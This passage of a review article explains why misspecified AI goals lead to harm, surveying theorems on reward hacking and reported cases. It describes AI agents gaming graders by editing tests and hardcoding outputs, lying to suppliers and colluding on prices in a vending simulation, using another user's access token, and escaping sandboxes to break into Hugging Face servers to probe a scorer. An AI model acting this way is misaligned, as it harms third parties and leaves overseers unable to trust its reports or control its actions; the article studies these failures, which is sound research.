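With a correct score for the crash, the same optimiser would reach an expected value of 0.81 at *k* = 5 and 0.90 at *k* = 50, so whether more power helps or harms depends on that one score. With the incorrect score, the value to people falls from the start, without the early improvement the family saw.

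Theorem 4.1 shows that one wrong score can make a goal catastrophic. It applies to any finite list of outcomes that people score from 0 to 1, as long as they don't give every outcome the same score or any outcome a perfect one. Cross and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a goal is catastrophic if the expected value to people falls to the lowest possible level as *k* grows, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser the agent uses. Changing the worst outcome's score to 1 and leaving the others alone produces such a goal, because no other outcome then scores as high. A designer can rule this out only by scoring every outcome correctly, which for a junction with 20 switches means more than a million settings.

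Theorem 4.2 gives a more hopeful result when people do regard some outcomes as perfect and use at least three different scores overall. Raising the worst outcome's score to 1 no longer guarantees disaster, because the perfect outcomes tie with it. To be catastrophic, a goal must also give every perfect outcome a lower score, so the number of errors required is the number of perfect outcomes plus one. If the family would be completely happy with any of 300 of the house's 1,000 possible states, it takes 301 errors, compared with one if they always see room for improvement.

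Staying below that number doesn't make a goal safe, though. With a single error, the worst state of the house ties with the 300 perfect ones. An optimiser that starts with equal chances for every state and follows the Boltzmann formula would end up in the worst state about once in 301 times. Another optimiser might choose the worst state every time.

Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, some catastrophic goal will pass any check that permits errors, however small the permitted rate. Such a goal can follow people's values closely almost everywhere, with a very thin spike at the worst point. They concede that this goal isn't particularly natural, and that they have shown only that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

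These results partly answer Neth. They show that a goal can lead to disaster even when it omits nothing, and they use only value scales that have a worst score, so his complaint about Theorem 2 doesn't apply to them. But they are weaker than the theorem they extend. When the conditions of Theorem 2 hold and the floors are low enough, every goal that omits an attribute ends badly, whereas Cross and colleagues show only that some goals that omit nothing do. A designer who got the weights roughly right might never encounter such a goal.

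### How much can a goal safely leave out?

Designers often simplify goals, so it would help to know which simplifications are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a demanding standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stated goal hackable if one way of behaving can score higher than another on the stated goal but lower on the intended goal. If no such pair exists, a higher score on the stated goal never means a worse result by the intended one.

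Skalse and colleagues also use the example of a cleaning robot. It looks after an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner mentions only the attic and the bedroom, the goal is unhackable, at least as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. If the owner mentions only the attic, the goal ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A goal can also leave out differences in importance. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting them equally does no harm. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the stated goal ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, and the owner wouldn't. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest that omissions are acceptable if everything left out matters less, taken together, than any single thing the goal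 includes.

This tolerance disappears once the robot can act at random. One robot might always clean only the kitchen, while another rolls a die each day, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. Under the goal that mentions the attic and the bedroom, the kitchen robot scores 0 but is worth 1 point to the owner. On average, the robot with the die scores a third of a point and is worth half a point. The stated goal ranks the robot with the die higher although it is worth less to the owner, so the goal is hackable after all.

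Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the robot may use any policy, including random ones. The only unhackable goals are then those that rank all policies exactly as the intended goal does and those that give every policy the same score, which makes them useless as instructions. One version of the proof works like the example with the die. Suppose we mix the best policy with the worst in varying proportions. One mixture will score the same as the kitchen robot by the stated goal, and one will score the same by the intended goal. If these two mixtures differ, any mixture between them will be better than the kitchen robot by one goal and worse by the other. The result still holds if the robot may use only policies that come close to the best stated score. But if it must choose from a finite list of policies that don't all lead to the same behaviour, there is always some unhackable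 goal that neither matches the intended ranking exactly nor gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues don't guarantee that this goal will be a simplification, by which they mean a goal that differs from the intended one only in treating as equal some policies that the intended goal ranks apart.

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Skalse and colleagues don't assume that attributes compete or that extra units are worth less, but they prove much less about harm. The robot with the die leaves its owner half a clean room worse off, and a robot that fully optimised the same goal would clean the attic and the bedroom and might well clean the kitchen too. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a goal as hackable even when the misranked behaviour is something very good that the robot will never discover. They give the example of a dishwashing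 robot, which is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable goal is far from certain to lead to hacking.

### How far the robot has to go

Both Theorem 2 and the catastrophe results of Cross and colleagues describe the limit, when the robot has pushed its score as high as it can go or *k* has grown without bound. Neth points out that such results don't show how soon things go wrong. A household robot that could get no further than a freedom of 1 would have left the family with a value of 3.85, far better than the 2 they started with. Experiments on trained systems have found similar curves that rise and then fall. Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to limit optimising power, for example with quantilizers, which choose among the better plans instead of taking the very best.

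*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) focuses on this dependence on capability. It studies goals that, like the housekeeper's, judge only outcomes and not the actions that produce them. A robot trained to copy a human cleaner would instead be judged on its actions.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary goal will use everything it knows about the world to reach a state that may look nothing like the present one. They set a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call any outcome below it catastrophic.

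Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed goal about outcomes ends up below the threshold. The designer could avoid this by supplying enough information about what people want, but the amount needed, measured in bits, is prohibitively large, whether the designer writes the goal by hand or has the system learn it from people's choices. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The second robot in the table of five plans was limited in this way. It could clean properly but could not throw out the schoolbags.

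All these limit results also assume that the stated goal never changes, but owners do change their minds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, a person who revises the goal often enough can keep gaining from the robot. But a robot that plans by its present goal has a reason to prevent such revisions and may do so, like the agent that walked around its user to keep collecting rocks.

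## Which of these shortcuts have real systems taken?

AI systems have been faking the measures of their success for years, mostly in simulations where nobody could be hurt. Cases like the eviction, in which a system achieves its stated goal but harms someone else, are harder to find among the older examples. Tests of language models in 2026 produced several, though most of these were also simulated.

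### Boats, blocks and a backwards vacuum

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming when they published their definition of it in 2020. Their article describes four trained systems that gamed their goals and gives the origin of each.

A system described in a 2016 article by Amodei and Clark steered a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish a race as quickly as possible. To help the system learn, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, a technique called reward shaping. With these extra rewards, going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over earned more than finishing the race, so the system learned to do that.

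In 2017, Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, because stacking the block would raise that face. Turning the block upside down on the table also raised it, so the arm flipped the block instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller description of the task would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They note that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

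The robot hand that hovered in front of a camera comes from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The system learned its reward from people's judgements rather than from a written formula, and the hand exploited the limits of what those people could see. The fourth system, from a 2019 project by Code Bullet, was a simulated robot that found a bug in the simulator, which let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of learning to walk. Krakovna and colleagues think the case is still relevant to the real world, where a traffic management system might find flaws in the routing software that its designers had never considered.

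People often tell a similar story about a home vacuum that learned to drive backwards because its bumpers were at the front. In the story, the vacuum registers fewer bumps but hits the furniture as often as before. The article by Krakovna and colleagues doesn't include it, and it is safer to treat it as an anecdote than as a result.

All four documented systems scored well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to track. The boat didn't finish the race, the red block never got onto the blue one, the hand held nothing and the robot didn't walk. These cases are good evidence that training leads systems to exploit loopholes, but weak evidence about whether a robot would evict residents, because settings like a simulated race track have no residents.

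### Language models in the grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao studied language models under more controlled conditions, in text versions of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In five of these worlds, the agent again has an observed score for the stated goal and a hidden score for the intended goal.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves in each world. The prompt showed the grid as a pattern of characters, the model's last few moves, which character represented the model, and which directions it could go in. It didn't mention a goal, a reward or any hazard. The researchers left these out partly so that the models would explore each world as if it were new, instead of recalling the safe behaviour from their training data.

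The table gives the average observed score, followed by the average hidden score:

| World | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.81 / 0.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 22.49 / 5.39 | 25.80 / 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.72 / 3.64 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 7.78 / 3.78 |
| Sokoban (a box in the way) | 37.42 / 28.52 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 42.40 / 34.10 | 32.32 / 22.82 |
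| Boat Race | −18.98 / −14.00 | 9.43 / 12.66 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 24.07 / 48.42 |

In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a square that carries a penalty. When the supervisor is away, the penalty affects only the hidden score, which is why GPT-5-mini's observed score was more than twice its hidden score. The models don't seem to have taken advantage of the supervisor's absence, since all four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there.

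Tomato Watering is a garden with a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed score was nearly four times its hidden score, which is consistent with using the bucket. Qwen3 Instruct's two scores were identical, so it evidently didn't use the bucket, but it didn't water much either. The best possible hidden score is about 15.

Sokoban is the world that most resembles the eviction, since the agent reaches its goal but damages something the goal leaves out. Çağatan and Zhao discuss it only briefly because the gap between the scores is not large. If the hidden score deducts at most 10 points for a stuck box, as in the original version, the gap can't be large, and GPT-5-mini's average loss of 6.4 points means the box got stuck in at least 64% of its episodes. For Qwen3 Thinking, the figure is at least 95%.

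The Boat Race is a small circuit inspired by Coast Runners, with arrows that give a reward when the agent crosses them in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3 Thinking completed laps and got more than double GPT-5-mini's observed score.

These models had no instructions and didn't know that they were earning points, so one could object that they weren't gaming the task. To address this, Çağatan and Zhao repeated the Boat Race with Qwen3 Instruct and explicitly told it to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the 48.42 that Qwen3 Thinking had reached without any instructions. They conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem.

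This conclusion seems too strong. Stating the goal closed slightly more than half the gap between the two models, and the test used only one model in one world. Nobody knows how many boxes would have ended up in corners if the prompt had asked the models to leave the box where someone could move it. The untrained models show that an agent can easily do well on one score and badly on another, but not that it was pursuing the first.

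### Training on the observed score

In their second experiment, Çağatan and Zhao avoid this problem by training four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed score, which makes it the stated goal. Before training, all four did about as badly as possible, and there was no such gap between their observed and hidden scores. After training, the largest model had an observed score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 in Absent Supervisor. In the Boat Race, it stepped back and forth across an arrow, which earned an observed score of about 22 but left its hidden score near zero.

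Training therefore widened the gap between reward and hidden score, even though both improved in these two worlds. The largest model's hidden scores rose from −62.5 in Absent Supervisor and −28.7 in the Boat Race, but its reward improved much more.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to what the models could do at the start of training. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds the shortcut almost at once. Training then strengthens the shortcut before the model has ever tried the safe route. The models resemble the housekeeper robot that happens to lock the door one afternoon, except that the robot had tried many other things first.

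Researchers tried to get the models to explore more by giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, giving the models more of their own history, and rewarding randomness. None of this prevented the shortcut. A prompt that encouraged the model to look at unvisited areas and question the obvious move only delayed it.

Training can also reinforce a plain mistake. On an island where the observed and hidden scores are the same, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal. The training encouraged this because an agent loses a point with every move, so one that drowns early loses fewer points than one that wanders.

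### A year of running a shop

The best evidence of systems that achieve their goal at other people's expense comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business. Its main test gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model must find suppliers, order stock by e-mail and deal with customers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* defines the score as the bank balance at the end. The model is told to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after one year, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

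In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in this test with an average balance of about $8,017. According to the business magazine Inc., it also colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided against it.

Later models behaved in similar ways. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described six solo runs by each of three newer models. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose.

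All three models lied by this standard. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a lower price, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying that lower price, and the competitor matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

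Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models compete at the same location and can write to each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its four games and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a separate set of simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed.

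The models sometimes broke these arrangements. In one competition, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals.

Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could control the competitor's prices. This is a small example of the instrumental reasoning behind the off-switch argument. Nobody had asked the model to gain power over its rivals, but doing so would have helped increase the balance.

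These cases belong with the eviction because the money really was in the account, just as the empty house really was clean. An auditor who checked the balance would find nothing wrong. The score didn't count the losses of suppliers who sold too cheaply or customers who never got their refunds.

The instruction to do whatever it takes weakens the comparison, though, because Ham asked only for a clean house. One could argue that a model given this instruction has permission to lie, and that its owner got what they asked for. But people who say this to a shop manager aren't usually asking for fraud, and a careful manager would know that.

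The model with the highest balance, GPT-6 Astra, gives some support to the second view. It averaged $15,515 in the same test, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. So a model could follow the instruction, and get the best result on record at the time, without deceiving anyone. In the table of five plans, by contrast, the plan that left the house cleanest was also the worst for the family. Honesty didn't guarantee a good result, though. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by that model and fewer cartels than before, but also a lower balance.

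A model may also realise that the shop isn't real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays a report from Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it thought customer complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may treat them worse than real ones, or better if it thinks someone is grading how it treats them.

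### A borrowed token and a break-in

Anthropic has described a case in which researchers testing Claude Opus 4.6 asked it to make a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposed change to a shared software project. The model didn't have the credentials it needed. Instead of asking for them, it found another user's personal access token and used it without permission, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Anthropic called this sort of behaviour "overly agentic".

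The harm was much smaller than an eviction, and a single episode is little evidence of how often such things happen. But it is closer to the story than the vending machine in one respect, because nobody told the model to do whatever it took. The researchers made a routine request and didn't say that one shouldn't use a colleague's keys without asking, which most people would consider too obvious to mention.

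The largest incident of 2026 also began with a task that outsiders were never meant to notice. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems based on real software flaws. Models taking the benchmark must demonstrate attacks on known weaknesses, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Some agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they got in on 11 July, reached a database that held the benchmark's solutions, and were active for two days before Hugging Face shut them out.

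OpenAI initially said that the models had guessed Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark and had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company also described them as "hyperfocused" on the test.

METR's later *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came to a different conclusion about what the agents were trying to achieve. It found that the trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible. The benchmark's builders had unknowingly included some flaws that can't be exploited, so an agent given one of these tasks could not pass honestly.

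OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without carrying out the required attack. They could have submitted these answers, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their methods and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

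So the agents set out to learn how the scorer worked, to trick or tamper with it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined in. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put the extra check in place, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

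METR had the written reasoning from about 1,300 runs, which is unusually direct evidence of motive. But there was far too much for a few people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The conclusion also applies only to a majority of the agents studied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining the attack, but it lists others, including finding the solution to a particular task. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore right about some of the agents.

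The incident fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming. The agents' stated goal was a passing score, but OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and a pass on an impossible task would have misled it. Suppose Ham's robot had to satisfy an inspector, but the carpet had a stain nobody could remove. The robot covers the stain with a rug, predicts that the inspector might look underneath, and breaks into a neighbour's house to look for a copy of the inspector's checklist. Covering the stain fakes the result the inspector is checking for. The robot breaks in only to make that trick work, but doing so harms a neighbour who was not part of its stated goal.

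Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. A few deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could see how the scorer responded. Many of the agents that took such risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose. Still, an agent that wanted only a high score for itself would have had no reason to help the others.

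The 700 agents that attacked were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but more than half of those that found the message board. The conditions were also unusual, with weakened safeguards and impossible tasks. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It also lists persistence as one of the causes, calling it valuable but able to amplify misalignment. An agent that gave up on its impossible task would have failed the test but would not have attacked Hugging Face.

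## Do the failures grow as systems become more capable?

In the table of five plans, each robot was more capable than the one before, and from the third onwards each did the family more harm. The invented figures guaranteed that result. Researchers have also compared weaker and stronger real systems, and their findings conflict.

The question is hard to answer partly because failures can grow in different ways. A system may game its goal more often, in more elaborate ways, or with more damaging results. A housekeeper that sweeps dust under the rug every day fails often but does little harm, whereas one that evicts the family does serious harm the first time. Capability also has several parts, since a system can get better at finding plans, at carrying them out, or at understanding what people mean. The five robots got better at finding plans and carrying them out, but none understood Ham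 better than the one before it.

### The car that never joined the motorway

The experiment that most resembles the eviction is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a system to merge a car from a slip road into traffic on a simulated motorway. They wanted everyone to have a short journey, with little speeding up and slowing down, but they rewarded the system for the average speed of the cars. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

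Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 50 km/h. If it stays put, the other 19 can travel at 60 km/h, and the average is 57 km/h even with the stationary car included. The reward is therefore higher when the waiting car never merges, even though its passengers can't get home.

As in the eviction, the measured improvement was real. Traffic flowed faster because the system had kept out a car that would have slowed it down. The main difference is that the system was driving the car it excluded, while the housekeeper has to force other people out.

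This was one of nine flawed goals that Pan and colleagues wrote for four simulated settings; the other three settings were pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. The researchers mainly varied the size of the network, but they also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. All of these help a system find plans or carry them out, but they don't help it understand what its designers meant.

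For five of the nine stated goals, the systems eventually did worse at the intended goal as their networks grew. In four of these cases, the drop came suddenly, when the networks reached a certain size and switched to a different kind of behaviour. Testing only the smaller networks would have given no warning of this. The other forms of capability gave similar but sometimes weaker results. In Riverraid, longer training first improved performance on the intended goal, then worsened it. With finer control, a traffic system got about the same reward but did worse at the intended goal. The pandemic system did only slightly worse with more testing for the virus.

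Whether a more capable system counted as worse also depended on what the designers included in their goal. The larger pandemic network imposed restrictions before the hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure because their intended goal included the political cost of restricting people who can't yet see a reason for it. A designer who left out that cost might have scored it as a success.

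For the remaining four goals, greater capability did not cause this kind of harm. One of these goals rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the intended goal was a high game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and picked up points as they passed checkpoints. Pan and colleagues wrote the flaws into the goals on purpose, so the experiments show what can happen when a goal is flawed, but not how often designers make such mistakes.

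### Pushing a measure too far

A system can also pursue its stated goal harder without becoming more capable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Developers often collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The stated goal is a high score from the reward model, and the intended goal is an answer that people prefer.

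Collecting enough human judgements to measure the difference would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it from examples, then used one of two methods to get a language model's answers to score highly on one of the smaller models. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself through training.

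In both cases, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers fitted these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* · (α − β · *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* · (α − β · log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The starting score is 0. The number α sets how much the model gains early on, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain.

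If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-*n* score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2. The gain is gone by the time *d* reaches 4, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before optimisation. With this formula, the peak always comes at half the value of *d* where the gain disappears, compared with about 37% of that value with the formula for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The extrapolation is modest in terms of *d*, which rises only from about 2.4 at 1,000 answers to about 3.2 at 60,000.

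They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The larger model didn't exploit the reward model any faster. Both peaked at almost the same *d*, with nearly the same gap between the score they were trained to maximize and the gold score, though the larger model had less to gain. The quality of the reward model mattered more, since larger reward models and more training examples led to higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 examples did barely better than chance.

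This seems to contradict the traffic experiment, but the two tests differ a great deal. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, one five times as large as the other, while Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. The language models could also only write answers, so a larger one could not discover a new kind of action comparable to parking on the slip road.

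*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so greater capability reduced one crude form of gaming. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the turning point must depend on how many human comparisons went into the measure, and examines how far developers should optimise with a given number of comparisons.

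### Training in reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into models that reason at length before answering. They train these models by reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. This training makes a model better at finding plans, but it may also reward the model for tricking the marking program. A rise in gaming after training could therefore come from either effect.

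*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings where they can game the task. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, but can withhold it from angry ones. In another, an e-mail assistant can hide a message recommending a better assistant. In a third, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the marking program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

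The researchers compared four pairs of models from before and after such training. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from examples of reasoning. In the other three pairs, gaming rose by at least 56%. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings but by only 43% in the others, perhaps because the training had included so much programming.

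Some of this increase came from the models becoming more capable. Before the training, they sometimes got stuck in the more complicated settings and never reached the point where they could cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the trained models thought about loopholes more often or just wrote out more of their thoughts.

Giving a model more time to think had a weaker effect. All six models tested at low and high effort gamed more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models gamed at least as often as at any other setting. Warnings helped somewhat. Forbidding the specific trick reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already gamed rarely. However, a developer wouldn't usually know which trick to forbid. An explicit option to give up on an impossible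 task greatly reduced gaming in models from OpenAI and xAI, but it had no effect on the others or slightly increased their gaming.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a much larger difference between V3 and R1-Zero, two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the same base model. V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. V3 gamed the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more gaming, but not as proof that it causes it, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

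Thaman tested 13 models in all, on jobs with several steps where both an honest solution and a shortcut were available. In one job, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. It came across a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied them in two. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Gaming on standard tasks | Gaming on harder versions |
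|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the tasks, but o3 gamed the standard versions nearly 12% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did. Their ability to solve the tasks therefore can't explain the difference.

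The research group EleutherAI found a similar gap between what models can do and what they tend to do. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the group expected reinforcement learning to teach Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to game their tasks. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and tried many variations of the training. Unless the researchers told the models to look for loopholes, they learned to use them very slowly, if at all.

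The group then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for loopholes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find them, and both exploited about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce gaming quickly, at least in smaller models and on a research group's budget.

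More of the same training may strengthen a model's inclination to favour what the grader rewards over what users want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting beliefs about what its users wanted and what the grader would reward. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

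### Longer and harder jobs

The harder versions of Thaman's tasks contained the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a typical model 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the shortcuts more often on the harder versions. For models that started near zero, the increase is too small to be reliable on its own, but an increase in all 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that a model that behaves well on an easy task may take a shortcut when the honest solution requires enough steps.

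Thaman also joined tasks into chains, so that each task used the results of the one before. Gaming was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. A model can check its own work in the first four tasks, but the fifth depends on data that only the grader can see. The jump may therefore be due more to the loss of that check than to the length of the chain.

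Programming agents face a similar problem on a larger scale. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from about 1,500 lines of code to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the features in ways the instructions required. The researchers measured gaming by the gap between the agents' scores on the two sets.

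All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. But the gap also grew with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of results, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. That figure doesn't describe typical results, and program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Still, a company that buys a stronger model and has it write a much bigger program could end up with a larger gap than before.

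In one extreme case, an agent assigned to write a compiler for the C programming language worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded the real compiler because it compared only the visible scores, much as the housekeeper considers only cleanliness.

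Deliberate tricks like this were rare. In a more typical failure, an agent built a database whose features worked separately but not together. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Most people would call that bad programming rather than cheating, but the database's owner would be equally disappointed by either.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently, also found that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of METR's findings. The figure doesn't rank the developers, and METR explains in its own post, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

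### Newer models from different developers

Researchers can measure cheating cleanly by giving models tests they cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated.

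In general, the more capable models cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer overall, cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects in one version of the test and 54% in another. On short, self-contained problems, it cheated in 2.9% of tasks in one version. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a developer's newer models don't always cheat more.

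The methods also differed. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite an instruction not to. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also used subtler tricks, such as returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The rates alone don't measure how elaborate the gaming is.

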